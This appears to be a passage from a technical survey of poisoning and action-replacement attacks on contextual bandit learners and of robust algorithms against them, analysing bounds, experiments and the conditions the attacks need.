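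The factor K − 1 appears because each non-target action has its own vector, so the attack has to distort the learner's estimate of each one separately. The factor 2d and the first logarithm together measure how much data it takes to estimate a vector with d entries. The last factor is the width of the confidence bounds. It includes β twice, once for the error in the learner's estimate and once for the optimism LinUCB adds to that estimate.

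The denominator contains αγ, the smallest lead the target can appear to have. It is at most half the smallest true gap between the target and the worst action, since in any context α times the target's mean is at most half the gap. Halving αγ quadruples the bound, because telling apart two means that are half as far apart takes four times as much data.

The first logarithm and β² each grow like log T, so the bound is of order $\log^2 T$. Combining Proposition 1 with LinUCB's general regret bound would give only order $\sqrt T$. The bound improves because the attack makes LinUCB's learning problem easier. Without the attack, the best two articles may be nearly tied for many readers, which slows learning. Under the attack, the target leads by at least αγ for every reader, so LinUCB quickly learns to choose it.

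The proof requires all mean rewards to be positive. If some are negative, the adversary can add a constant to every reward in its own calculations. Liu and Lai report in their 2023 paper that this works in a simulation with rewards between −1 and 1. They also extend the attack to generalized linear models, in which the mean reward is a fixed increasing function of the inner product. These models suit clicks better than a linear model, which can predict a click rate above 1.

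### LinUCB when the adversary has to learn the rewards

The adversary now doesn't initially know the action vectors, and it doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses. It observes the contexts, the learner's chosen actions and the rewards, and it knows which actions were executed. It still needs to know α, or a positive lower bound on it. This is a substantial requirement, because the adversary must know in advance that some action is clearly worse than the target in every context.

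Liu and Lai's attack replaces each known quantity in the formula with an estimate. When the learner picks a non-target action, the adversary proceeds as follows.

1. It fits a vector to each action by ridge regression, using its own records.
2. It computes a lower confidence bound on the current mean reward of every non-target action, and takes the action with the smallest bound as its candidate for the worst.
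3. It puts the estimated rewards of the target and the candidate into the formula for the mixing probability $\epsilon_t$. If the result is below ½ it uses ½, and if the result is above 1 − α it uses 1 − α.
4. It runs the target with probability $\epsilon_t$ and the candidate otherwise, and records the reward.

Useful data are scarce because a successful attack leaves few rounds in which the learner picks a non-target action. The adversary therefore uses each of these rounds to estimate the rewards of both the target and the candidate, through importance sampling. If it ran the candidate, it divides the reward by $1-\epsilon_t$, records the result for the candidate, and records zero for the target. If it ran the target, it divides the reward by $\epsilon_t$, records the result for the target, and records zero for the candidate. With $\epsilon_t = 1/2$, for example, the value recorded for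 the candidate is double its reward half the time and zero the other half, which averages out to its true mean.

The adversary limits the mixing probability because early estimates can be badly wrong and could push it close to 1. The adversary would then divide the candidate's rare rewards by a number close to zero, and a single click could dominate the estimate. Within the limits, it never multiplies a target reward by more than 2 or a candidate reward by more than 1/α. The limits do no harm once the estimates are good, because the correct probability lies between them whenever the attack margin holds.

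The adversary's errors make the apparent rewards of non-target actions deviate from $(1-\alpha)m_t$. In each round, the deviation is at most a small multiple of the adversary's own confidence widths for the target and the candidate. These widths obey the elliptic potential lemma too, so they shrink as the attack goes on, and the learner's estimates still approach $(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{target}}$. The bound on attacked rounds becomes

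$$A \le \frac{2d(K-1)}{(\alpha\gamma)^2}\,\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{d\lambda}\Big)\left(2+\frac{4d}{\alpha}\sqrt{K\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{d\lambda}\Big)}\right)^{2}(\beta+\kappa)^2 ,$$

which is of order $\log^3 T$.

Liu and Lai say that not knowing the rewards adds one factor of log T to the bound. That is correct for the dependence on T, but it also adds a factor of $d^2K/\alpha^2$. Ignoring logarithms, the bound grows like $d^2K/(\alpha\gamma)^2$ when the adversary knows the rewards and like $d^4K^2/(\alpha^4\gamma^2)$ when it doesn't. With six-dimensional contexts and ten actions, the factor of $d^2K/\alpha^2$ matters much more than the logarithm.

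### Which learners the proofs cover

The second attack does not depend on the learner's algorithm, so the adversary can try it on any contextual bandit. But the proof that it succeeds uses LinUCB's scores and widths. Proposition 1, the result that covers every learner with sublinear regret, assumes the adversary knows the rewards.

The environment LinUCB observes drifts while the adversary is still revising its estimates. Neither a regret guarantee for a fixed environment nor LinUCB's own guarantee covers this drift, so the proof has to track directly how the adversary's errors affect LinUCB's estimates.

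Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, study the same problem in a setting where actions also influence which situation comes next. Their adversary learns the rewards as it goes. They prove a theorem for a whole class of learners, but it requires the learner to have sublinear dynamic regret, which compares it in each episode with the best policy for the environment it perceives in that episode. They acknowledge that this is a stronger condition than ordinary sublinear regret, where the benchmark is fixed. They also prove separately that attacking UCB-H, an algorithm designed for fixed environments, takes only a logarithmic number of swaps.

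For linear contextual bandits, the evidence that the attack works on learners other than the optimistic ones in the proofs comes from experiments.

### The experiments

Liu and Lai ran the experiments mentioned in the previous section on three datasets, with ten actions, six-entry contexts and a million rounds, and averaged the results over ten runs. In the first dataset, which is synthetic, the first entry of every context and every action vector is 1, and the other five are random numbers between about −0.45 and 0.45. The second uses ratings of ten jokes by 38,432 users of the Jester website, and the third uses ratings of ten films by 7,344 users of MovieLens.

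The experiments on the two real datasets use six-dimensional vectors fitted to users and items, with a random user drawn in each round and artificial noise added to the reward. The ratings therefore supply realistic contexts and action vectors, but the experiments don't test what happens when real feedback departs from the linear model.

The table gives the number of rounds in which the learner chose the target and, for the case where the adversary had to learn the rewards, the share of rounds in which the learner chose something else.

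| Learner | Data | No attack | Attack, rewards known | Attack, rewards unknown | Non-target share, rewards unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinUCB | Synthetic | 8,681 | 981,019 | 916,141 | 8.4% |
| LinUCB | Jester | 16,927 | 911,677 | 875,285 | 12.5% |
| LinUCB | MovieLens | 13,303 | 969,119 | 887,373 | 11.3% |
| Thompson sampling | Synthetic | 5,047 | 981,113 | 918,404 | 8.2% |
| Thompson sampling | Jester | 18,038 | 908,488 | 862,557 | 13.7% |
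| Thompson sampling | MovieLens | 9,759 | 956,821 | 825,035 | 17.5% |
| ε-greedy | Synthetic | 2,125 | 982,123 | 973,379 | 2.7% |
| ε-greedy | Jester | 5,909 | 971,651 | 939,090 | 6.1% |
| ε-greedy | MovieLens | 3,274 | 980,066 | 935,294 | 6.5% |

Even when the adversary started without knowing the rewards, every learner chose the target action in more than 82% of rounds, compared with less than 2% without an attack. Under every attack and on every dataset, ε-greedy took the least manipulation to capture. It probably helps the adversary that ε-greedy has no confidence widths prompting it to retry actions that look bad.

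The attack requires more interventions than the word "logarithmic" suggests. On synthetic data, LinUCB chose other actions in about 84,000 rounds, and the adversary intervened in nearly all of them (the exceptions were rounds when its replacement happened to be the action LinUCB had picked). On a website, this would mean intercepting up to one in twelve of the first million page views. For Thompson sampling on MovieLens, it would be more than one in six.

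The theorems don't guarantee even that much over the experiment's one million rounds. With γ = 1, the largest value possible in the synthetic data, and the paper's other settings, the bound on attacked rounds is more than three million when the rewards are known and in the trillions when they are unknown. The bound for unknown rewards would fall below the total number of rounds only for horizons of tens of trillions. The attack does far better in practice than the analysis suggests. Not knowing the rewards multiplies the bound by about a million, but it multiplied the observed number of non-target rounds by between 1.4 and 4.4.

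It's also hard to tell from these results how the cost would grow over a longer run. If it followed $\log^3 T$, ten times as many rounds would raise the cost by a factor of only about 1.6, and the share of non-target rounds for LinUCB on synthetic data would fall from 8.4% to about 1.3%. But the experiments don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Liu and Lai explain in the 2023 version that they set α to 0.2 throughout, and that the target may therefore be the worst action in some rounds.

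In the synthetic data, the mismatch is larger than this remark implies. An attack margin of 0.2 means that in every context the worst action earns at most 60% of what the target earns. Mean rewards cluster around 1 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.15, so the worst of ten actions usually earns more than 60% of the target's reward. The attack evidently works even when the margin condition is violated, which makes it more worrying in practice, but the $\log^3 T$ rate is not proven under these conditions. Liu and Lai describe the measured costs as sublinear, and curves over one million rounds can't support a stronger claim.

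### Attacks on deployed systems

All of this evidence comes from simulations. None of Liu and Lai's papers reports an attack on a deployed system.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, criticise the standard reward attack for assuming that the adversary can rewrite the feedback in every round. They argue that nobody can keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real customers, and that practical attackers register fake accounts or generate fake clicks instead. They don't report an attack on a deployed system either.

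The objection also applies to action replacement, since the adversary must be able to see and change each chosen action before it runs. A compromised server or a dishonest company that delivers the pages might provide that access, but fake accounts don't, so the realistic adversary here is probably an insider or a supplier.

An adversary without this access can still succeed, though. Zeng and colleagues study one who can only add fake records to the history of a bandit without contexts. Each record must have a valid reward, such as a one-star rating. Against UCB, their simplest attack waits until the learner has picked a non-target action a number of times proportional to log T. It then adds enough of the lowest possible ratings to push that action's average below a cautious estimate of the target's average. The exploration bonus grows so slowly that, with high probability, UCB won't try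 the action again within the horizon. The learner therefore chooses the target in all but a sublinear number of rounds, and the attack needs only a sublinear number of fake records.

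## What the adversary needs for the attack to work

Liu and Lai's attack on linear contextual bandits requires a target that beats the worst action in every context, an attack margin α that holds across all contexts, and positive mean rewards. A learner isn't necessarily safe when one of these conditions fails. In some cases the attack still works but the adversary has to interfere more, and in others the attack pushes the learner away from the target.

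### When the target is the worst action

In the earlier example, ignoring contexts, the click rates are 0.10 for sports, 0.06 for politics and 0.02 for gardening. An adversary who wants to promote gardening but never changes the action when UCB picks it can at most lower the other two rates to 0.02. With the rates equal, UCB keeps choosing all three topics about equally often, so the adversary has to intervene in about two thirds of all rounds for as long as the site runs.

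In 2020, Liu and Lai proved an impossibility theorem for attacks whose target is the worst action. If the adversary can attack only on the order of log T rounds, then with probability at least 1 − δ (for δ below ½), UCB picks non-target actions at least on the order of $T^c$ times, for any exponent c below 9/(64K). With any other target, their attack limits the number of non-target picks to order log T.

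The proof relies on the fact that every reward the learner records for a non-target action comes from an action at least as good as the target. The average recorded for a non-target action therefore can't fall below the target's true mean, except through noise. The adversary can raise the target's average by running better actions in its place, but order log T substitutions, spread over N picks of the target, raise it by only order (log T)/N. As N grows, this increase and the target's exploration bonus both shrink, and UCB selects the less-explored actions again.

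The theorem doesn't rule out capture in the sense of $T - o(T)$ target choices, because $T^c$ is sublinear. With three actions, c is below 0.047, so $T^c$ is still less than 2 after a million rounds and, ignoring constants, overtakes log T only after more than $10^{42}$ rounds. The exponent is this small because of a step in the proof that compares the learner's estimation error with its exploration bonus, and it probably greatly understates how often UCB returns to the other actions.

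Running sports whenever the learner picks gardening would cost one attacked round for each target choice, but the adversary doesn't have to do so every time. Suppose it runs sports in place of gardening with a small probability q, and gardening in place of everything else. Gardening then appears to lead by 0.08q. If the learner's perceived regret is at most $\sqrt T$, setting $q = T^{-1/4}$ gives

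$$\text{non-target choices} \le \frac{\sqrt T}{0.08\,q} = 12.5\,T^{3/4}, \qquad \text{expected swaps of the target} \le qT = T^{3/4}.$$

Both are sublinear, so an adversary with a larger budget can capture the learner even when the target is the worst action, provided some other action is clearly better. Ma and Zhou's attack on a target with maximum loss uses the same technique. However, this attack needs a large budget. The bound allows 395,000 non-target choices in a million rounds, and it falls to about 1% of rounds only when the horizon reaches a trillion. A small budget is enough when the target is not the worst action.

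Liu and Lai warn that the number of actions the adversary must change may grow linearly with the number of rounds if the target action is the worst one in most contexts. They advise the adversary to pick a better target.

### One margin for every context

Liu and Lai's assumption that the target beats the worst action in every context does not, without a further condition, imply that a single positive α works for all contexts, as they infer. Let the context be (1, z), with z greater than 0 and at most 1. Politics, the target, has a click rate of 0.3 for every reader, and gardening, the worst article, has a click rate of 0.3 − 0.2z. Politics beats gardening for every reader, but the ratio of their click rates approaches 1 as z approaches 0, so no single positive α works for all readers. For any fixed positive α, the formula for the mixing probability gives a negative number whenever z is below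 1.5α, because gardening's click rate then exceeds (1 − α) × 0.3.

The inference is valid if the set of contexts is compact, which for vectors means bounded and containing its boundary. A finite list of readers is compact, for example. The worst action's mean reward divided by the target's is then a continuous function on a compact set, so it reaches its maximum at some context, and that maximum is below 1. By the same argument, γ, the target's smallest mean reward, is above zero. In the example above, adding z = 0 would make the set compact, but politics and gardening tie there, so the original assumption would fail.

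Without a uniform α, the outcome depends on how often near-ties occur. Since gardening is always the worst article, the adversary can show it whenever the learner picks anything but politics, which gives politics an apparent lead of 0.2z. Suppose that z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that perceived regret is 1,000 over a million rounds. The learner may ignore politics for all readers with z below 0.07, which is about 70,000 rounds. For the other readers, each pick of another article adds at least 0.2 × 0.07 to perceived regret, so the learner can make at most 1,000/(0.2 × 0.07) ≈ 71,000 such picks. It therefore picks politics in at least 85% of rounds.

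Suppose instead that the readers get closer to the tie over time, with z = 1/t in round t. A learner could then avoid politics in all million rounds with a total perceived regret of less than 3 clicks, so low regret no longer requires it to pick the target. The learner's own margin condition, introduced later, similarly limits near-ties between its best actions.

Proposition 1 would hold without the factor 2 in the definition of α, because the mixing probability is valid as long as the worst action earns at most (1 − α) times what the target earns. The factor 2 keeps that probability at ½ or more, which matters to an adversary who has to learn the rewards.

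### Positive mean rewards

The attack makes every other action appear to be worth (1 − α) times as much as the target. If the target's mean reward is −0.2 and α is 0.1, the other actions appear to be worth −0.18, which is better than the target, so the attack drives the learner away from the target. The definition of the attack margin also stops being meaningful when the target's mean m is negative, because (1 − 2α)m is then greater than m and even a target that is the worst action satisfies the inequality.

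If the adversary adds a constant c to every reward in its calculations, as Liu and Lai suggest, the other actions appear to be worth

$$(1-\alpha)(m + c) - c = (1-\alpha)\,m - \alpha c .$$

With c = 1, this is −0.28 in the example, which is below −0.2. The worst action must then earn −0.36 or less to satisfy the attack margin. A linear learner can represent the extra term −αc only if some combination of the context entries is constant. This holds for Liu and Lai's synthetic contexts because their first entry is always 1.

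### When actions share a parameter vector

Wang et al. study linear bandits in which each action has a fixed feature vector $x_a$ and all actions share one unknown vector θ, so lowering the estimated reward of one action can change the estimates for others. Their adversary alters rewards, and C measures how much it alters them. They call a problem attackable for a given target action if, against every algorithm with sublinear regret, some attack with sublinear C makes the learner pick the target in $T - o(T)$ rounds.

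Their test looks for a fake vector $\tilde\theta$ that makes ε as large as possible, subject to

$$\langle x_{\text{target}}, \tilde\theta \rangle = \langle x_{\text{target}}, \theta \rangle, \qquad \langle x_{\text{target}}, \tilde\theta \rangle \ge \langle x_a, \tilde\theta \rangle + \varepsilon \ \text{ for every other } a, \qquad \|\tilde\theta\| \le 1 .$$

The equality lets the adversary leave the target's rewards unchanged, which keeps the cost sublinear. The inequality makes the target the best action by at least ε, and the limit on length keeps the fake rewards on the same scale as the true ones. Wang et al. prove that the problem is attackable if and only if the largest possible ε is positive.

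The paper's example has three actions with features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and θ = (1, 1). The true rewards are 1, 3 and 1, and the target is (0, 1). Since the target's reward has to stay at 1, the fake vector must have the form (b, 1), which gives the other two actions rewards of 2 + b and 2 − b. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, and the target can't have the highest reward. This happens because the other two feature vectors add up to four times the target's, so with the target's reward fixed, lowering one action's reward raises the other's.

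LinUCB itself resists every sublinear attack on this problem. If it picked the target in nearly every round, unaltered rewards for the target would far outnumber the adversary's alterations, and LinUCB would learn that the second entry of θ is close to 1. It would then estimate a reward of about 2 or more for one of the other actions and switch to it. The full proof also has to show that the exploration bonuses don't reverse this comparison.

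Without the third action, the problem becomes attackable. The fake vector (−2, 1) gives (1, 2) a reward of 0 and leaves the target's reward at 1. (The vectors need rescaling to meet the length limit, but this doesn't affect the example otherwise.) An adversary who replaces actions can't carry out this attack, because the target is the worst action and the only rewards available are 1 and 3, which can't average to 0. If such an adversary doesn't replace the target when the learner chooses it, it needs a fake vector that passes the test and keeps every apparent reward at or above the lowest true reward.

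An ordinary bandit with unrelated actions corresponds to feature vectors at right angles. Wang et al. conclude that such a bandit is always attackable, because the adversary can lower each of the other rewards separately. Their proof allows the adversary to lower them as far as necessary, ignoring the limit on length, so the conclusion depends on the adversary being able to report low enough rewards.

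The adversary doesn't need to know θ in advance. In Wang et al.'s attack, it spends the first $\sqrt T$ rounds faking rewards so that the target looks best. The learner therefore keeps picking the target, and the adversary uses the target's true rewards to estimate its mean and run the test. Against LinUCB, the adversary changes the rewards by a total of order $T^{3/4}$ over the whole attack, up to logarithmic factors.

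### Bounded rewards and decisions in several steps

A click is 0 or 1, so an adversary can't report −5 clicks without revealing the tampering. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies the effect of this restriction when each action also affects the next situation. A learner goes through T episodes of H steps each, and all rewards, including altered ones, must lie between 0 and 1. The adversary wants the learner to follow a target policy, which names one action for every situation and step. It may interfere only when the learner departs from that policy, since interfering with target choices would typically make the total interference grow linearly with T.

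Under these rules, altering rewards alone fails for some combinations of problem and target policy, and so does replacing actions alone. For example, both can fail in a visit with two pages. On page one, the site can feature politics (the target) or sports, and either gets 0.1 clicks on average. On page two, the target article gets 0.1 clicks from readers who saw politics, who arrive bored, and 0.9 from readers who saw sports, who arrive in a good mood. When the learner picks sports on page one, the adversary has the following options.

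| Interference | Apparent total after picking sports | Total after picking politics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Report no click | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Show politics instead | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Show politics and report no click | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.2 |

Suppressing the click on page one can't offset the benefit on page two, where the learner picks the target article and the adversary has to leave it alone. Replacing the action removes that benefit but produces only a tie, so the adversary has to do both to make sports look worse. If rewards had no lower limit, the adversary could report −1 on page one and would not need to replace the action.

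In the combined attack, whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the adversary executes the target action instead and reports a reward of zero. It needs no knowledge of the environment to do this. Rangi and colleagues prove that the attack succeeds against any learner whose regret is of order $\sqrt T$. The number of replaced actions and the total alteration of rewards are each of order $\sqrt T$ divided by the target policy's smallest mean reward, which takes the place of γ.

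The negative result for reward attacks doesn't apply to contextual bandits with a separate parameter vector for each action. The current choice in these bandits doesn't affect later rounds, so the adversary only needs to report zero reward for every non-target action, provided the target's mean reward stays above some positive number. Zero is a linear function of the context, so the perceived environment still satisfies the assumptions of LinUCB's theorem.

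*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends Wang et al.'s test to problems with several steps in which both the rewards and the chances of reaching each next state are linear in known features. With a single step, the extended test reduces to the test for linear bandits. For the problem that Rangi and colleagues used to show that reward attacks can fail, the largest ε is −0.1.

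They also checked the test's predictions on three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car on a hill and a pendulum. Because these tasks aren't linear, they trained a neural network to produce approximately linear features. For each task, they collected 100 learned versions that the test classified as vulnerable and 100 that it classified as robust. Attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable versions and failed in 88% to 95% of the robust ones, depending on the task and the measure of success. Different training runs on the same task could produce different classifications, so a "robust" result applies to one learned set of features, not to the task itself.

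### Promoting a target with very low rewards

Limits on rewards also affect how much fake data the adversary must plant before UCB starts, as Zeng and colleagues calculated in *Beyond Reward Suppression*. If the target's mean is well above the lower limit, on the order of K log T fake records are enough. Otherwise, the adversary also has to raise the target's average by some amount ρ.

With rewards between 0 and 1, raising the average takes about ρT top ratings, because T rounds of genuine feedback will dilute them. Each of the other actions needs about $9\sigma^2 (\log T)/\rho^2$ bottom ratings, enough to shrink its exploration bonus below ρ. The total is

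$$\rho T + \frac{9\sigma^2 (K-1)\log T}{\rho^2},$$

which is smallest when the first term is twice the second. An adversary who wants the lowest cost must therefore spend about two thirds of it on praising the target. The total is of order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$, and Zeng and colleagues prove that no attack of this kind can do better to leading order, if it has to make UCB pick the target in every round. For ten actions, σ = ½ and a million rounds, the formula gives about 124,000 fake records, some 82,000 of them for the target.

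A test of the attack used ratings from MovieLens, counting four stars or more as a success. The target was the film *Glitter*, which had 11 successes in 669 ratings. UCB picked it in every round after the attack, in every repetition. Under an attack that only suppressed the other films, UCB still picked those films in nearly half of a million rounds.

### Attacks on contexts

An adversary who falsifies contexts misleads the learner before any action runs, so the attack doesn't depend on which rewards the adversary can produce afterwards. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) describes an attack on learners that predict rewards with a neural network. In this attack, the adversary sees contexts and choices but no rewards. It trains a model to imitate the learner's choices and uses the model to find small changes to the contexts that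 should make the learner pick a bad action.

They define an "attackability margin" for each attacked round,

$$\text{margin} = \Delta - 2Lu ,$$

where Δ is the true gap between the best action and the target, u is the largest change the adversary may make to any entry of a context, and L limits how fast the mean reward can change with the context. Telikani and Gandomi interpret a positive margin as a sign that the changes are large enough to close the gap, but the formula implies the opposite. The changes can lower the best action's apparent reward by at most Lu and raise the target's by at most Lu. If the margin is positive, the best action still looks better to a learner with accurate estimates.

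The paper's main theorem states that the learner's regret is at least the number of attacked rounds times the average positive margin, minus lower-order terms. The margin is a sensible measure of the damage when an attack succeeds. But a learner with accurate estimates would resist the attack in exactly the rounds counted in the bound, so the bound is hard to accept as stated.

The experiments don't depend on that theorem. On data from the review site Yelp, between 77% and 79% of attacks succeeded against two learners that use optimistic estimates, 66% against one that uses Thompson sampling, and 53% and 58% against two designed to resist manipulation. R-NeuralUCB, the most resistant of these, picked the target in 47% to 55% of pulls under budgets of 60 to 350 attacks, averaged over three datasets. Under Liu and Lai's action replacement, the best earlier attack in the comparison, it picked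 the target in 21% to 33%. However, Telikani and Gandomi define the target as the action with the lowest estimated reward in each round. If Liu and Lai's attack had to pursue the same target, it lacked the condition that lets it succeed with few attacks.

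## Guarantees that assume a limit on the attacks

An adversary who can swap actions in at most A rounds can distort a learner's records by only a limited amount. A learner given A can allow for the worst possible distortion, so its guarantee covers the true regret instead of the perceived regret. Liu and Lai's 2020 paper on bandits without contexts includes such a defence. For contextual bandits, the best defences come from research on altered rewards. They also apply to swapped actions because a swap is a special case of an altered reward.

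### MOUCB

Suppose the learner has picked sports N times. At most A of the rewards recorded for sports came from another article, and no article's mean reward differs from that of sports by more than D, the difference between the highest and lowest means. Swaps can therefore shift the average for sports by at most AD/N. Liu and Lai's proposed defence, MOUCB ("maximum offset UCB"), widens UCB's confidence bound to allow for this shift.

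The learner doesn't know D and has to estimate it from records that the adversary may have distorted. MOUCB therefore begins by picking every action 2A times. Even if the adversary spends all its swaps on making the best action look worse and the worst action look better, the apparent difference between them is still at least D/2, leaving noise aside. Doubling the apparent difference gives a safe substitute for D. After the trial rounds, the learner picks the action with the highest value of

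$$\hat\mu_a + \text{width}(N_a) + \frac{2A}{N_a}\,\max_{i,j}\Big\{\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j + \text{width}(N_i) + \text{width}(N_j)\Big\},$$

$$\text{width}(N) = 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{K}{N}\log\frac{\pi N}{\sqrt{3\delta}}} .$$

The width contains a factor K because the rewards on file for one action may come from up to K different actions.

Suppose the click rates are 0.10 for sports, 0.06 for politics and 0.02 for gardening, with A = 1,000 and no noise. The learner tries each article 2,000 times. If the adversary shows gardening in 1,000 of the sports trials, the average for sports falls to 0.06. The apparent difference between best and worst is then 0.04, which the learner doubles to 0.08. Its allowance for sports is 1,000/2,000 × 0.08 = 0.04, which raises the score for sports to its true rate of 0.10. Politics gets the same allowance and at first ties with sports. But the adversary has no swaps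 left, so every further pick of sports earns clicks at the true rate, and the allowances shrink as the picks add up.

Liu and Lai prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of MOUCB is at most

$$\sum_{a \neq \text{best}} \max\left\{ \frac{8\sigma^2K}{\Delta_a}\log\frac{\pi^2T^2}{3\delta},\;\; A\left(\Delta_a + 2D + 8\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2K}{A}\log\frac{4\pi^2A^2}{3\delta}}\right)\right\},$$

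where $\Delta_a$ is the gap between action a and the best action. For a fixed problem, this is of order max(log T, A). If the adversary can afford only order log T swaps, which is enough to capture UCB, MOUCB's regret stays logarithmic.

The constants in this bound are too small. The last step of the proof solves an inequality with two terms on the right as if only the larger one counted, so the correct constants may be up to four times as large. The proof also counts chosen actions, although the paper defines regret through the rewards received. Switching between the two adds at most AD. Neither point changes the order of the bound.

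In the paper's test, ten actions had mean rewards from 0.1 to 1.0, and the adversary's target action had a mean of 0.6. The adversary could make at most 2,000 swaps in ten million rounds, and MOUCB was run with a limit of A = 3,000. MOUCB picked the best action almost as often as UCB does without an attack, whether the adversary knew the mean rewards or had to learn them. Under the same two attacks, UCB's regret grew linearly.

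MOUCB gives up reward at the start for this protection, whether or not anyone attacks. With a limit of 3,000 and ten actions, it spends its first 60,000 rounds on trials and earns about 27,000 fewer units of reward than it would by always picking the best action. That loss is small over ten million rounds. But on a site with ten articles and a million readers, MOUCB with a limit of 50,000 would spend every round on trials.

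### From swapped actions to altered rewards

Liu and Lai wrote in 2020 that the defences then available did not apply to action replacement. But defences against an adversary who alters rewards after seeing the learner's choice do apply, by the following argument.

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in some round the learner picks $a_t$ but the adversary runs $e_t$ instead. If the environment had also drawn a reward for $a_t$, that reward would differ from the one the learner records by at most 1. An adversary who could rewrite rewards could therefore have produced the same record by running $a_t$ and changing its reward. This means the learner cannot distinguish an attack with A swaps from a reward attack with corruption C of at most A. If a theorem bounds regret by an increasing function of C for every such reward attack, the same bound holds for action replacement with A in place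 of C.

The estimate C ≤ A is often too pessimistic. An adversary who replaces actions has to decide before the reward exists, so the noise in the reward still averages to zero whatever the adversary does. It is then enough to count how far each swap moves the mean:

$$r_t = \mu(x_t, a_t) + \underbrace{\mu(x_t, e_t) - \mu(x_t, a_t)}_{\text{corruption}} + \text{noise} .$$

If click rates range from 0.02 to 0.10, each swap changes the mean reward by at most 0.08, so 1,000 swaps amount to a corruption of at most 80. The learner can use the figure of 80 only if it is given limits on both the number of swaps and the differences in click rate between articles.

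The theorems on altered rewards usually bound the true regret of the chosen actions. The true regret of the executed actions differs by at most 1 in each attacked round, so adding A to the bound gives a bound for the executed actions.

Most of these theorems also assume that all actions share one parameter vector, while the model that Liu and Lai attack has a separate vector for each action. Stacking the K vectors into one, as described earlier, satisfies this assumption but raises the dimension from d to dK. With the six-entry contexts and ten actions in their experiments, the stacked vector has 60 entries. Stacking probably overstates the difficulty, because a general bound for 60 dimensions does not use the fact that each reward depends on only six of those entries.

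### Strong and weak adversaries

Much of the research on altered rewards assumes a weak adversary, a model that goes back to *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018). In each round, the adversary knows the probability that the learner will pick each action, but not which action the learner will draw. It fixes the altered reward of every action before the draw, and the corruption in that round is the largest of these changes.

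Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that the difference between strong and weak adversaries is equivalent to a difference in counting. Any adversary can write down, before the learner draws its action, what it would do in response to each possible choice. Let $c_t(a)$ be the change it plans if the learner picks a. Then

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^T |c_t(a_t)|, \qquad C_\infty = \sum_{t=1}^T \max_a |c_t(a)| .$$

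A bound in terms of $C$ limits the damage a strong adversary can do with a given amount of actual interference, whereas $C_\infty$ also counts interference the adversary planned but never carried out.

The difference between C and $C_\infty$ matters a great deal for action replacement, where the adversary plans to swap the action only if the learner does not pick the target. Suppose the target is politics and the adversary runs gardening whenever the learner picks sports. The plan then includes a change of 0.08 in every round, from 0.10 to 0.02. If the learner soon settles on politics, so that the adversary swaps the action in only 1,000 of a million rounds, C is at most 80, but $C_\infty$ is 80,000. A regret bound with a term proportional to $C_\infty$ still holds, but that term is a thousand times larger than a reader who mistakes $C_\infty$ for C would expect. Because $C_\infty$ grows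 linearly with the horizon, the bound does not guarantee sublinear regret.

*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a result that does not carry over. It extends a bound of order $d\sqrt T + d^{3/2}C$ from independent contexts to contexts that depend on previous ones, as when the same reader clicks through several pages. The paper assumes the adversary commits to a change for every action before the learner draws its action, so $C$ is the sum $C_\infty$ above.

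Some algorithms also fail against a strong adversary because of how they estimate rewards. A learner that picks actions at random often divides each reward by the probability of the action it picked, to compensate for the rounds in which it picked something else. If it picks sports with probability 0.01, each click on sports counts as 100. A weak adversary who wants to suppress these clicks has to commit to the change in every round before the learner picks, and about 99 times out of 100 the change has no effect. A strong adversary waits until the learner picks sports and then removes the click, which shifts the estimate by 100 while changing the actual reward by only 1.

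Randomness is what gives the learner its advantage over a weak adversary. LinUCB doesn't randomise, so anyone who knows its past data can compute its next choice, and having to commit in advance is then no handicap. Liu and colleagues designed a randomised algorithm that does benefit. It works in phases that double in length, draws actions from a fixed distribution during each phase, and afterwards discards those whose estimated reward is too far behind the leader's. The margin for discarding includes an allowance for corruption. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is of order

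$$d\sqrt T + \min\{\,dC,\ \sqrt d\, C_\infty\} ,$$

where the learner has to be told which of the two allowances to use. This result holds for a fixed set of actions. Liu and colleagues left open whether a learner can get the $\sqrt d\,C_\infty$ term when the set of available actions changes from round to round, as it does with contexts.

### CW-OFUL: giving less weight to uncertain observations

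*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives the central result for linear contextual bandits under a strong adversary. The adversary sees the available actions, the learner's choice and the true reward before deciding how to change that reward, so the reduction applies. The paper's algorithm, CW-OFUL ("confidence-weighted OFUL"), modifies OFUL, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' shared-vector version of LinUCB.

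OFUL itself does badly because guarding against corrupted rewards widens its confidence intervals in every round. Write $x_t$ for the features of the chosen action and $s_t = \sqrt{x_t^\top V_t^{-1} x_t}$ for the learner's uncertainty about it, which is the confidence width without its multiplier β. Changing the reward in round t by $|c_t|$ can shift the learner's estimate by up to $|c_t|\,s_t$, in the same units as β. When the learner has little data on actions like $x_t$, $s_t$ is close to its maximum, a constant, so the total error can be of order C. To be safe, the learner has to increase β by that amount in every round, including rounds that nobody attacked. Since the uncertainties $s_t$ add up to order $\sqrt{dT}$, the regret bound gains a term of order $C\sqrt{dT}$.

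CW-OFUL changes the regression. It gives the observation in round t the weight

$$\omega_t = \min\{1,\ \tau / s_t\},$$

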